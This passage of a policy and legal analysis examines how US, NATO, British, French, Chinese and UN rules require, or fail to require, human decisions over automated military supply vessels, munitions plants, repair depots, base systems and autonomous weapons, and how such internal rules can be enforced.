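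Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, points out that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly, because developers remain "fully accountable" for code that AI writes or modifies. This gives reviewers a reason to be careful but no extra time. The same instruction, which describes AI as "a significant force multiplier" for software development, tells teams to automate testing and security checks as far as practical and to move decisions to the lowest practical level. If an AI tool produced hundreds of critical changes a day, reviewers could end up approving them by reflex, as operators can with a weapon's recommendations.

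Some evidence suggests that careful oversight is worthwhile. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for its software teams, cites research in which organisations that rapidly adopted AI coding without matching oversight had more duplicated code and declining quality. It also cites a 2025 industry report that linked better results to the design of oversight rather than the amount of AI used. These are correlations, and well-run organisations may be better at both oversight and programming.

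The way the department buys software may add to the difficulty. The instruction's preferred way to buy software is the "software acquisition pathway", a process for quick and repeated releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), by two Purdue University researchers, examines whether that pathway suits AI, which depends on changing data and evolving models. Frequent releases make it easier to correct a bad model but give reviewers more to approve.

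Public affairs, like software, is a non-weapon field with an approval rule. According to ExecutiveGov, a Pentagon instruction calls on the department's organisations to plan how personnel will oversee and approve the output of generative AI. Under that instruction, people review the AI's work itself, such as a draft press release. A similar rule for the forklift would have someone approve its routes, which neither the software instruction nor Standard 882E requires.

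An organisation can also ask to be excused from the software instruction by requesting an "exception to policy" through an internal website, which explains the process. The instruction sets no grounds for granting an exception and no limit on how long one may last. It does not bar requests for exceptions to the human-approval duty.

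## What the rules require of automated supply, factories and bases

The US Army is already buying machines that do supply and factory work with few or no people. An uncrewed cargo vessel, an automated shell plant and a base whose gates and power supply run on software all fall outside Directive 3000.09, as long as nobody adds a weapon. They are mainly subject to the Pentagon's general rules on safety and software.

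Other laws might keep people in place or move them out for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress requires the armed forces to keep their own repair workforce and restricts the hiring of contractors as base guards. Explosives-safety rules, by contrast, require managers to expose as few people as possible to the hazard.

### An uncrewed supply vessel

On 1 October 2026, the Acting Secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to speed up work on several kinds of autonomous equipment, including resupply watercraft, and to field them by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Army's current boats are ageing, depend on a small group of experienced mariners, and would be obvious targets in a Pacific war.

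*Autonomous Resupply Vessel (ARV)*, a request for proposals that closed in June 2026, describes one vessel the department wants. The request came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The vessel would carry at least two shipping containers, weighing up to 26.5 short tons each, on a round trip of at least 1,600 nautical miles. Its engines and other critical systems would have to last the whole voyage without anyone on board to fix them. The department may need dozens of these vessels.

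The Defense Innovation Unit counts "reducing the need for trained mariners" among the advantages of autonomous watercraft. In *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft* (2026), the U.S. Army's logistics staff writes that autonomy "is not about replacing Soldiers" but about protecting them, and that mariners will learn to control and defend robotic systems. The two statements are compatible if the Army has too few mariners and wants each to handle several boats. Neither statement sets a minimum number of people.

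On each voyage, the vessel would cross the ocean by itself, but a person would still steer the final approach by remote control. For a smaller vessel that carries at least 18,000 pounds (about eight tonnes), the Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Low Profile Vessel (ALPV)* calls for one person to be able to control several craft, with remote control mainly for the first and last mile. But it also favours vessels that can operate autonomously in ports and keep going after losing communications. At 12 knots, the minimum speed it calls for, a 2,000-nautical-mile trip takes almost seven days, and an operator might be unable to reach the vessel for much of that time.

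These are a buyer's preferences. The Defense Innovation Unit lists remote control of the final approach among its "desired attributes", so the unit could leave it out of its next request without breaking any rule.

The rules that bind the Army would not stop it either. Directive 3000.09 excludes the vessel because it is unarmed. The White House's memorandum on civilian AI probably doesn't apply, because carrying supplies through a war zone isn't routine logistics. NSPM-11 requires AI to be controllable, but a program rather than a person could do the monitoring. The department's ethical principles require a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but deactivating the vessel would be difficult if the radio link had failed. Operators are supposed to be able to sink the smaller vessel remotely, but that also needs a link, so it might have to rely on an automatic cut-out instead.

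An international traffic rule may be a bigger obstacle to an unattended voyage than anything in the Pentagon's AI policy. The Defense Innovation Unit wants the larger vessel to manoeuvre in line with the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGS). Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing" and by other available means. An empty vessel can comply if cameras, microphones and software count as a look-out. If the look-out has to be a person, someone ashore would have to watch the cameras throughout, and a vessel sailing without communications would break the rule. The Army's logistics staff is working with international regulators "to shape maritime policies supporting military autonomous systems", which suggests that the Army expects such rules to matter.

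Nobody has to approve removing the crew as such. The Defense Innovation Unit invites companies to convert crewed vessels to sail without crews. It plans to buy a prototype through an "other transaction" agreement, a kind of contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules. If the prototype succeeds, a production contract could follow without further competition. Telle's guidance gives a new acquisition executive for autonomy central authority over such purchases. That official will presumably decide whether to buy the vessel, while others accept its remaining safety risks under Standard 882E.

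The Army is also working on automated supply over land. *Redefining logistics* (Jones, 2025) describes an experiment in April 2025 in which an uncrewed vessel delivered an uncrewed ground vehicle full of supplies to shore. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that in August the Army chose six companies to supply autonomous vehicles that would resupply infantry and evacuate casualties. Carrying wounded soldiers would not bring such a vehicle under Directive 3000.09, because the directive's exclusion depends on whether the vehicle is armed.

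Adding a gun to an uncrewed boat would make the weapons rules apply. Defence Blog's *Pentagon wants dozens of robot cargo boats* quotes a House committee's draft defence bill for 2027, which supports uncrewed escorts with "defensive effects" for the Army's crewed watercraft. If an escort carried a gun that selected its own targets, the gun might qualify for one of the exemptions from senior review for supervised defensive weapons. The exemption is looser if the gun protects the uncrewed escort than if it protects a crewed boat. Under either exemption, an operator would have to be able to stop the gun, though the boat itself could sail without supervision.

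### An automated shell plant

Chambers (2026), in *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*, reports that the Army began building its Future Artillery Complex on 15 July at the Iowa Army Ammunition Plant. The Army owns the plant and a contractor runs it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*, the complex will load, assemble and pack 155 mm artillery shells, using robotics and automation to protect operators and keep quality consistent. The plan therefore includes operators, but the announcement does not commit the Army to keeping them.

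General Dynamics has already gone further at another plant that loads 155 mm shells. A visitor quoted in the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* said that "all of the processes were automated". The company had never loaded this type of shell. The government supplied the technical instructions and pressed for quick production, and the company chose to automate. A contractor trying to meet a deadline can therefore determine how many people work on a line without any official deciding what the number should be.

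The U.S. Army's *People and progress* is more reassuring. It reports that even the "fully automated" line for 40 mm ammunition in Iowa relies on human oversight. Trained staff examine X-rays of munitions for defects, and the Army is testing AI to help them. An official named Duncan says that people will always stay in the loop, however good the technology becomes. The account is good evidence of how the plants work now, but Duncan's statement is a prediction and does not bind the department or its contractors.

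Explosives-safety rules, by contrast, encourage keeping people away. The Pentagon's rules follow what specialists call the "cardinal principle": expose as few people as possible, for as short a time as possible, to as little explosive as possible, consistent with safe and efficient work. If a robot can fill shells as safely as a worker, the principle favours the robot, and a production line with nobody near it would satisfy the principle best.

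The words "safe and efficient" allow some role for people. Someone may have to clear a jammed machine with a live shell inside, and a malfunction might be more dangerous if the plant had no one left who understood the process. These are reasons to keep a small trained crew within reach, but the crew need not approve the machine's normal work.

A civilian mandate that required a worker beside each machine would put people back in the path of an explosion. Requiring someone to be in a protected control room, able to stop the line, would fit the cardinal principle much better.

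#### How the rules reach a contractor

Directives and instructions bind the department, so a private company is usually bound only by its contract or by a law that applies to it directly. For explosives, the Pentagon has long used a standard contract clause (252.223-7002 in its purchasing rules). It requires the contractor to follow the department's safety manual for ammunition contractors, DoD 4145.26-M, and to include the clause in subcontracts that involve ammunition or explosives. The manual is the rule that most clearly applies to the factory floor, and its version of the cardinal principle encourages the contractor to move people away from there.

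Standard 882E binds the contractor only if the contract cites it. The software instruction applies to the department's own organisations, so its requirement for human approval would probably cover the code of a company's private production line only if an official wrote that requirement into the contract.

The Army could use a contract to keep people in charge, for example by requiring a qualified inspector to make the final decision on any X-ray that shows a possible defect. That would make Duncan's promise an obligation for that plant. The Iowa contract began as an "undefinitized" action, meaning that work could start before the two sides had agreed on every term, so in principle the Army could have negotiated such a requirement. It could also drop the requirement later by agreeing on a change with the contractor, without asking Congress or rewriting department-wide policy.

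Workplace-safety law applies to private employers even if their contracts don't mention it. Executive Order 12196, signed by President Carter in 1980, requires federal agencies to have safety programmes but exempts military personnel and "uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". The Labor Department's regulation under the order treats naval operations and the design of tactical vehicles as uniquely military, but treats supply services, vehicle repair and public works like the same work in private industry.

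The exemption would therefore probably cover the supply vessel on a mission, but not civilian employees at a repair depot or a base's power plant. The exemption makes little difference to automation, because workplace-safety law protects workers and has nobody to protect if the employer removes them. Where workers may be nearby, the law can require a guard around a robot arm or a safe way to shut the arm down for repairs.

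### Repair depots and the core-logistics law

The strongest legal argument for keeping human workers concerns the government depots that overhaul military equipment. The U.S. Code's *Contracting for Performance of Civilian Commercial or Industrial Type Functions* (2024) limits what the armed forces may hand over to contractors. Its section 2464 calls it "essential for the national defense" that the Pentagon maintain a core logistics capability that is "Government-owned and Government-operated", including "Government personnel". An unofficial copy of that section, *Core logistics capabilities*, updated in April 2026, has the same wording and lists no amendment since 2023.

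The section requires the core capabilities to include those "necessary to maintain and repair" the weapons and other equipment that the armed forces need for their war plans. Despite its title, it has little to do with moving supplies. Filling new shells is production, so the section would not normally cover the Iowa line.

It could cover repairs to the supply vessel. If the Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, identified the vessel as necessary for those plans and it became operational in 2028, the government would need its own ability to repair it by 2032. Commercial products bought with no more than minor modifications are exempt, but converting a crewed boat to cross an ocean without a crew is presumably more than a minor modification. The repair organisation would then have to keep human staff, even though the vessel had no crew.

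The reference to "Government personnel" suggests that the depot could not replace all its mechanics with robots. But that phrase appears in the opening statement of what the country needs, and the operative duty is less clear on this point. The Secretary must have core work done at "Government-owned, Government-operated facilities" and give them enough work to stay efficient and competent. A lawyer could argue that the government still operates a depot run by its own software. Even if the law does require government personnel, a handful of technicians might be enough, because it sets no minimum number and does not list any decisions they must make.

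The way the law measures work would not prevent a gradual reduction in workers either. Every two years, the Pentagon must tell Congress how much core repair capability it needs, in "direct labor hours". Suppose robots cut the labor needed to overhaul an engine from 1,000 hours to 100. The reported need would also fall by nine-tenths, and the depot could meet it with far fewer people. Congress might notice the drop, but it would not in itself break the law.

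Section 2466 also bars a military department from spending more than "50 percent" of its yearly depot maintenance funds on contractors, and the rest must pay for work "by employees of the Department of Defense". A depot with no employees probably could not meet that requirement. One with a few employees and a great deal of expensive machinery probably could, because the section sets no minimum number of workers.

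Both sections allow waivers, which are subject to more outside scrutiny than the waiver in Directive 3000.09. The Secretary can let contractors compete for core work after finding that national defence no longer requires the government to do it, but must report to four congressional committees and wait through 30 days of continuous session. The Secretary can also waive the 50 percent limit for national security reasons, one fiscal year at a time, but must make the decision personally and give Congress the reasons.

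Section 2464 is also closer in aim to a civilian mandate than the explosives or workplace-safety rules are. Congress wanted "a ready and controlled source of technical competence" for emergencies, which is one reason to keep people involved in automated work, since they could take over if the machines failed. But the section guards against dependence on private companies, and a depot could become just as dependent on its own robots without handing any work to a contractor.

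### A base run by software

The *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a briefing from the U.S. Army's autonomy office, lists a team responsible for resupply, casualty evacuation, surveillance and "Fixed Site Protection". The last task could involve cameras, patrol robots or guns, each of which would fall under different rules. A base protected this way might also use software to manage its power supply and open its gates.

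The rules are most likely to require human oversight for the power system. An AI program that decided which buildings lost power in a shortage could easily count as high-impact under the White House's memorandum on civilian AI, because one of the buildings might be a hospital. The department would then have to provide suitable human oversight unless its chief AI officer waived the requirement, though having a person watch the system might be enough. The memorandum would not apply if the program were part of a national security system, as it might be if the same supply powered a missile-warning radar.

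Section 2461 of the same chapter of law would matter if a company offered to automate the power plant and run it. It forbids the department to transfer civilian employees' work to a contractor without a formal cost competition. The contractor must beat the employees' bid by 10% of the personnel costs in that bid or by $10 million, whichever is less. If those costs were $20 million, the company would have to save the government at least $2 million. Officials would also have to consult the affected employees at least monthly while preparing the decision.

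None of this applies if the base buys the software and runs the plant itself, because the work stays with the government and there is no competition for it. The software could eliminate the same jobs either way, but only the company's offer would trigger the legal protection.

Section 2465 gives guards similar protection by barring the Pentagon from spending its funds on contracts for "firefighting or security-guard functions" at a military base. The ban has exceptions for some overseas bases, for functions already under contract on 24 September 1983, and for government-owned installations that private companies operate, such as the Iowa plant.

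The section appears to be in force, but one exception may have changed. The official 2024 text also allows firefighting contracts of up to a year when troops are unavailable because they are deployed. An unofficial copy of the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on contracts for performance of firefighting or security-guard functions*, updated in March 2026, no longer limits that exception to firefighting or to deployments. The copy does not record an amendment, so it is unclear whether Congress changed the law. If it did, a base short of troops could hire contract guards for up to a year.

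Whether the ban covers an automatic gate depends on what the base buys. *Prohibition on Contracting for Firefighting or Security-Guard Functions*, a supplement to the purchasing rules, defines guard functions as those for which the base's commander is responsible, including work to protect buildings and property. If a company's software and staff decided who could enter, the contract would look like one for guard functions, and the ban would probably apply. If the base bought and operated the gate itself, the contract would be for equipment, and the ban would not prevent the commander from removing all the guards.

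Directive 3000.09 covers only the weapons on a base. A patrol robot that films an intruder and calls a guard is an unarmed platform, so it falls outside the directive. If the robot chose by itself which intruders to target with a dazzling light, it would probably be an autonomous weapon. It would then need senior review, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons covers only those used against equipment. If an operator selected each intruder, the robot would be semi-autonomous and would not need that review.

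Under the Department of Defense's rule, a supervised automatic gun that protects a base from sudden or massed attacks is exempt from the review only if the base is an installation "with personnel". If the Army automated a remote depot and withdrew the last worker, a gun protecting it would lose that exemption. The Army would then have to obtain senior approval, have an operator choose the gun's targets or find another exemption that fits.

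The exemption depends on people being present, which is about as close as the directive comes to discouraging a fully unstaffed base. This effect is probably accidental, since the drafters presumably meant to make it easier to protect people under attack. The directive sets no minimum number of personnel, so one caretaker might preserve the exemption, and the caretaker would not need authority over the gates or the power supply.

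### Rules, aims and human decisions

In the table, a "yes" means that a person must make some decision, which may come long before the machine starts work.

| Case | Rule | Main aim | Does it require a human decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply vessel | Directive 3000.09 | Allow human judgment over the use of force | No, unless the vessel is armed |
| Supply vessel | International collision regulations | Prevent collisions | Unclear: the vessel needs a look-out, but perhaps not a person |
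| Shell plant | Explosives-safety manual, through clause 252.223-7002 | Expose as few people as possible | Not about the line's routine work; it favours moving people away |
| Shell plant | Workplace-safety law | Protect workers who are present | No duty to keep a worker on the line |
| Repair depot | Sections 2464 and 2466 | Keep repair skills and work within the government | No, although they probably require some employees |
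| Base power | White House memorandum on civilian AI | Make high-impact AI safe | It requires suitable human oversight, but not approval of each action, and allows waivers |
| Base power | Section 2461 | Make contractors compete on cost with civilian employees | Yes, about transferring work to a contractor, but not about automation |
| Base gates | Section 2465 | Limit the hiring of contract guards | No |
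| Base guns | Directive 3000.09 | Allow human judgment over the use of force | Yes, before use if the gun needs senior review; otherwise it depends on the type of weapon |
| All three, where the standard applies | Standard 882E | Prevent accidents | Yes, when someone must accept a remaining safety risk |
| All three, for the department's own software | Software instruction 8430.01 | Make software safe and secure | Yes, for AI-generated changes to critical functions |

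## NATO's principles and the policies of other states

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it leaves out the US Army's supply vessels, shell plants and depots. NATO and Britain have much broader rules. NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, part of the AI strategy that its defence ministers endorsed in October 2021, "apply across all types of AI applications". They cover software that orders spare parts as well as software that guides a missile. On scope alone, they would be a better model for a civilian mandate than the American directive.

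### NATO's six principles

The member states and NATO's own organisation commit to following six principles throughout the life of an AI application:

- **Lawfulness:** they will develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where these apply.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** they will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility.
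- **Explainability and traceability:** AI will be appropriately understandable and transparent, and reviewers will have ways to verify it.
- **Reliability:** each application will have explicit, well-defined uses, and NATO or its members will test its safety, security and robustness in those uses.
- **Governability:** AI will allow appropriate interaction between people and machines, and someone or something must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
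- **Bias mitigation:** they will take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.

Apart from lawfulness, NATO's principles closely resemble those the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020. Suppose a member's navy buys an uncrewed supply vessel that uses AI to steer. The principles apply even though the vessel is unarmed, so the navy should test it, make someone responsible for it and have a way to deactivate it. But the principles set no standard for how closely anyone must watch the vessel. The navy decides what interaction is "appropriate" and could decide that one officer ashore is enough for 20 vessels.

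The principles also apply only to AI. NATO's plan for autonomous systems applies them to "AI-enabled" ones, so an uncrewed vessel that followed a fixed route using conventional programming could fall outside them.

The strategy describes the principles as a "baseline" for members and says they do not supersede existing national or international obligations. The principles are a political commitment, and the strategy sets no penalty for ignoring them. A member that wants to bind its own forces has to write a national rule.

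### The review board and its missing standard

In October 2022, defence ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each NATO member nominates one person from government, academia, industry or civil society. The board's main task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO calls this a "process standard", which presumably means it would cover how a team develops and manages an AI system.

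NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) said the board would finish the standard by the end of that year. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated in July, lists the start of the work but not its completion. It also lists even minor items such as a web portal and a product catalogue, so NATO has probably not issued the standard, or at least not published it.

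The board has little power to check compliance. People who lead AI projects within NATO's own bodies periodically assess themselves against the principles, and those bodies must comply with the standard once it exists. For member states, using the board's toolkits is optional, so nobody at NATO would check whether the navy's supply vessel followed the principles. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI, which is a reasonable aim but gives it another reason to keep its demands light.

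NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. NATO kept the six principles and called it "vital" to start using generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible. It promised more standards and assessment templates, and a network of places to test AI. Almost three years after first promising to test its AI, NATO also acknowledged that it needed to learn more about which testers and certification bodies were available.

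One paragraph of the revision, on the military and civilian workforce, comes close to the concerns behind a civilian mandate. It says AI may require retraining and "changes in job roles". The paragraph treats the loss of human tasks as a matter for managers and does not suggest that people should keep any particular task.

Since then NATO has mostly worked on adopting technology faster. Its Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025 aims to bring new technology into members' forces within 24 months, partly by helping them to "accept risk". The plan also calls for NATO approval standards. In March 2026, a NATO test range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems. Such tests could provide some of the outside scrutiny that the review board lacks, though they may show only whether a machine works.

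In July 2026 the alliance also launched the "NATO Engine", which is meant to help defence suppliers use existing factories, especially civilian ones. This could complicate a civilian mandate that exempted military production, because a factory that made both car parts and drones might have to keep people in charge only when making the car parts.

### Britain's rule for all defence AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence has an internal rule, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), with nearly the same scope as NATO's principles and more detailed duties. It is better known as JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936). The ministry circulated it internally in the first half of 2024 and that November published the first part, which it describes as its "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

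JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including robotic, autonomous and digital systems, according to *Implementing dependable AI in defence* by the law firm Burges Salmon. That includes support systems such as a depot's AI-driven forklift, which is robotic, and a program that forecasts demand for spare parts, which is digital.

Every team that uses or develops AI must assess its ethical risks, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). JSP 936 also sets levels of approval. The ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, designed a toolkit around those levels to show teams who must own a risk, based on how serious it is. The forklift's team would therefore work out what could go wrong and take the result to the right person, presumably someone more senior if the risk is serious.

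The American safety standard, 882E, also requires an official to accept a machine's remaining risks. But it deals only with accidents, while an ethical assessment could also cover whether the depot is giving up too much control over its work.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* sets out five ethical principles for AI. The one on responsibility calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. This is closer to a civilian mandate than anything in the American or NATO principles, which call for human responsibility and a way to deactivate a misbehaving system. But it leaves the form of control open, so a manager might meet it by setting limits on a warehouse system once a year.

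Outsiders also cannot easily check how teams rate risks. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, which accompanies a discussion tool made with Dstl, says the second part of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public. The rating determines who must own the risk, so a team that rated its forklift's risk too low could avoid senior scrutiny, much as an American service could avoid review by misclassifying a weapon as exempt.

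Responsible AI Senior Officers are supposed to guard against this. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed one to oversee compliance with the ethical principles. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) gave the softer task of "embedding the right culture" to what seems to be the same post, when the ministry was still choosing people for it. Burges Salmon's description of later guidance says the officers are accountable for ethics and compliance work in their organisations. They belong to the organisations they oversee, so they are not independent inspectors.

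The Ministry of Defence wants to be able to assure ministers "and, ultimately, Parliament" that its AI is responsible. The officers' first report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), is a step towards that. The appointments it announces show that the ministry has begun to apply JSP 936, but they are weak evidence that the ministry has changed or stopped any project because of it.

Second-hand accounts of a June 2026 report say that Britain may let AI choose targets. If these accounts are right, the change may be smaller than it sounds. The 2022 policy paper requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepts that people can provide this by setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand. A munition that searched a valley and chose which radar vehicle to attack could satisfy that policy if a commander had set suitable limits on the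 area, time and type of target. The team responsible for it would still have to assess its ethical risks under JSP 936.

### The Political Declaration, France and China

The United States has promoted its approach abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, which the State Department says includes decision-support software and systems for finance and payroll.

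Under the declaration, endorsing states should have senior officials oversee "high-consequence" uses, including but not limited to weapons. They should also test their AI, train its users to understand its limits and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A state could count an automated fuel depot as a high-consequence use, since a failure could ground an air force, but it could also decide not to. The first version's clearest example of a decision reserved for people was a commitment to keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped it.

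France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, took the same position in a 2021 opinion. The term covers only weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits set for them and act without any human commander assessing the situation. The committee accepted weapons that identify and attack targets by themselves if a commander has first assessed the situation and set limits on time, space and purpose. The radar-hunting munition could therefore be acceptable in France as well. The opinion concerns lethal weapons and does not address depots or factories.

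China does not appear to have published an internal rule comparable to Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936, so its diplomatic statements are the main guide to its policy. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it said that states should keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. In an earlier paper, from 2018, it defined lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, including only those that nobody could stop once they had started. A Chinese drone with an off switch would fall outside that definition even if nobody used the switch. China addressed both papers to other states, so they are poor evidence of what it requires of its own officers.

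### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after working past its deadline to finish the text.

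Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the resulting elements at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of war applies to it, and require human judgment and control to ensure that its use is lawful. They also include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

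In a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of doing", not on its intended purpose. A drone that could complete an attack by itself would therefore probably meet the description even if its users always chose the targets. The American directive leaves unclear whether capability or intent matters, but it lets a weapon count as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only targets an operator has selected. The chair's distinction between a particular formation and a class of targets is almost the same as the directive's.

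Targeting software is still a difficult case. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons and technological components". That wording could cover software that commands an armed drone, but probably not software that only ranks targets.

The experts reached consensus partly by cutting the text. A draft circulated in July included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), argued in August that these requirements helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four, along with ethical considerations and references to design and development. It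 says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. According to the chair, the final version still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

These cuts seem inconsistent with the states' own policies. Under the Pentagon's principles, AI should be traceable and reliable, and under NATO's it should also be explainable. Evidently, some governments will accept a word in a policy they control but not in a text that might become law. Cutting "design and development" also matters because the American directive mainly regulates how engineers design weapons. An agreement that covered only the use of weapons would leave their design to national rules.

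States also disagree about what the agreed references to human judgment and control mean. Türkiye, a NATO member, said these references set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and wanted negotiations on a binding protocol. The Turkish and Russian positions would leave a treaty about as flexible as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

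The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished early on the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

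About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. A large majority was not enough because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, since states have now agreed to work on an instrument, but the governments that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block the instrument's adoption.

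Even a strong treaty would cover only weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists a lunchtime side event called "Military AI Beyond Weapons" during the final week of the experts' talks. A peace group and a German foundation organised the session, which compared the security exceptions in European and South Korean AI law. It was not part of the formal negotiations.

### Whether the broader rules are weaker

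| Policy | Scope | Legal force | Who approves | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binds the US Department of Defense | Senior officials, for weapons that need review | No reviews as of 2019; apparently no count since 2023 |
| NATO's principles | All defence AI | Political commitment | No outside approver; NATO's project leaders assess themselves | Work on a standard began in 2023, with no recorded completion by July 2026 |
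| JSP 936 | All British defence AI | Internal ministry rule | Depends on the level of risk | Senior officers appointed; progress report in 2025 |
| Political Declaration | All military AI | Not legally binding | Each state's senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Endorsements by more than 50 states |
| French ethics opinion | Lethal weapons | Advice, in line with government policy | Commanders authorise use within set limits | The published opinion |
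| China's position papers | Mainly weapons | Diplomatic statements | Not specified | Statements at the UN |
| UN elements of 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons | None yet | None | None yet |

NATO's principles and the Political Declaration are broader than Directive 3000.09 but weaker. They cover depots and factories as well as weapons, and a principle that has to suit both payroll software and missiles will probably be vague. Neither gives a named official the power to refuse a particular system.

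Yet the UN elements are narrow and have no legal force, while JSP 936 is broad and requires an assessment from every team. How much a document requires seems to depend more on the number of governments that must agree to it than on its scope. NATO has to satisfy all its members, and any party to the UN convention can block a decision, but the British ministry can give its own staff an order. JSP 936 also avoids some of the vagueness by setting different levels of approval for different risks.

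A legislature could copy that method for freight or power supply, with light duties for a program that orders stationery and stricter ones for a program that can cut off supplies or power to a hospital. It would also have to list the decisions that people must make. Without that list, managers at a British depot could assess the risks of running its warehouse with no staff, find someone senior enough to take responsibility for them and go ahead. The 2022 principle would still require a means of human control, but limits that a manager had set in advance might satisfy it.

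## Who can enforce an internal rule, and how long such rules last

If the US Army fielded its radar-hunting munition without the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires, it would be breaking the directive. But the directive sets no penalty, and everyone it puts in charge of compliance works for the Department of Defense.

### What happens if the military ignores the directive

The Army's superiors could act first. The Department of Defense gives "policy oversight" of autonomous weapons to its Under Secretary for Policy, who could object and take the matter to the Deputy Secretary or the Secretary. Either could order the Army to withdraw the munition or remove the officials responsible. They could also waive the review if they decided the munition was too useful to lose. Military lawyers might advise against a waiver, but The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth's Pentagon has fired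 the military's top lawyers, which may make others less willing to object.

The department's inspector general could investigate, and federal law protects service members who report a breach of a law or regulation to that office or to Congress. But the inspector general can only recommend changes, not impose them. In the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), a recommendation is "unresolved" if management has neither agreed to carry it out nor proposed another remedy. The Secretary can also stop an investigation to protect national security, although Congress must be told. The office's independence is also in dispute. According to Just Security, the administration suddenly dismissed the previous inspector general, took nearly a year to appoint a successor, and chose someone whose past ties to the administration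 worried critics.

Military justice is poorly suited to this kind of breach. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime to disobey a lawful general order or regulation, or to be derelict in one's duties. But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, regulations that only give general guidelines may not support a charge of disobedience. Much of Directive 3000.09 assigns offices work, such as developing test standards, rather than prohibiting specific acts by individual soldiers. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against an officer who launched the munition after a direct order not to. Military law does not cover most of the civilian officials who run weapons programmes, though the department can discipline them.

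Congress has the most power of anyone outside the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Congress could write the directive's requirements into statute, demand more notices, or restrict funds for autonomous weapons. A ban on funding a particular weapon would be hard to evade, but it would have to pass both chambers and probably get the President's signature. A few worried members could only ask questions and publicise the answers.

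### Why an outsider can rarely sue

The public has no right to comment when the department rewrites the directive. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but it exempts general statements of policy and any rule that involves "a military or foreign affairs function". A campaign group therefore could not persuade a court to strike down a weaker directive on the ground that the department had not consulted the public.

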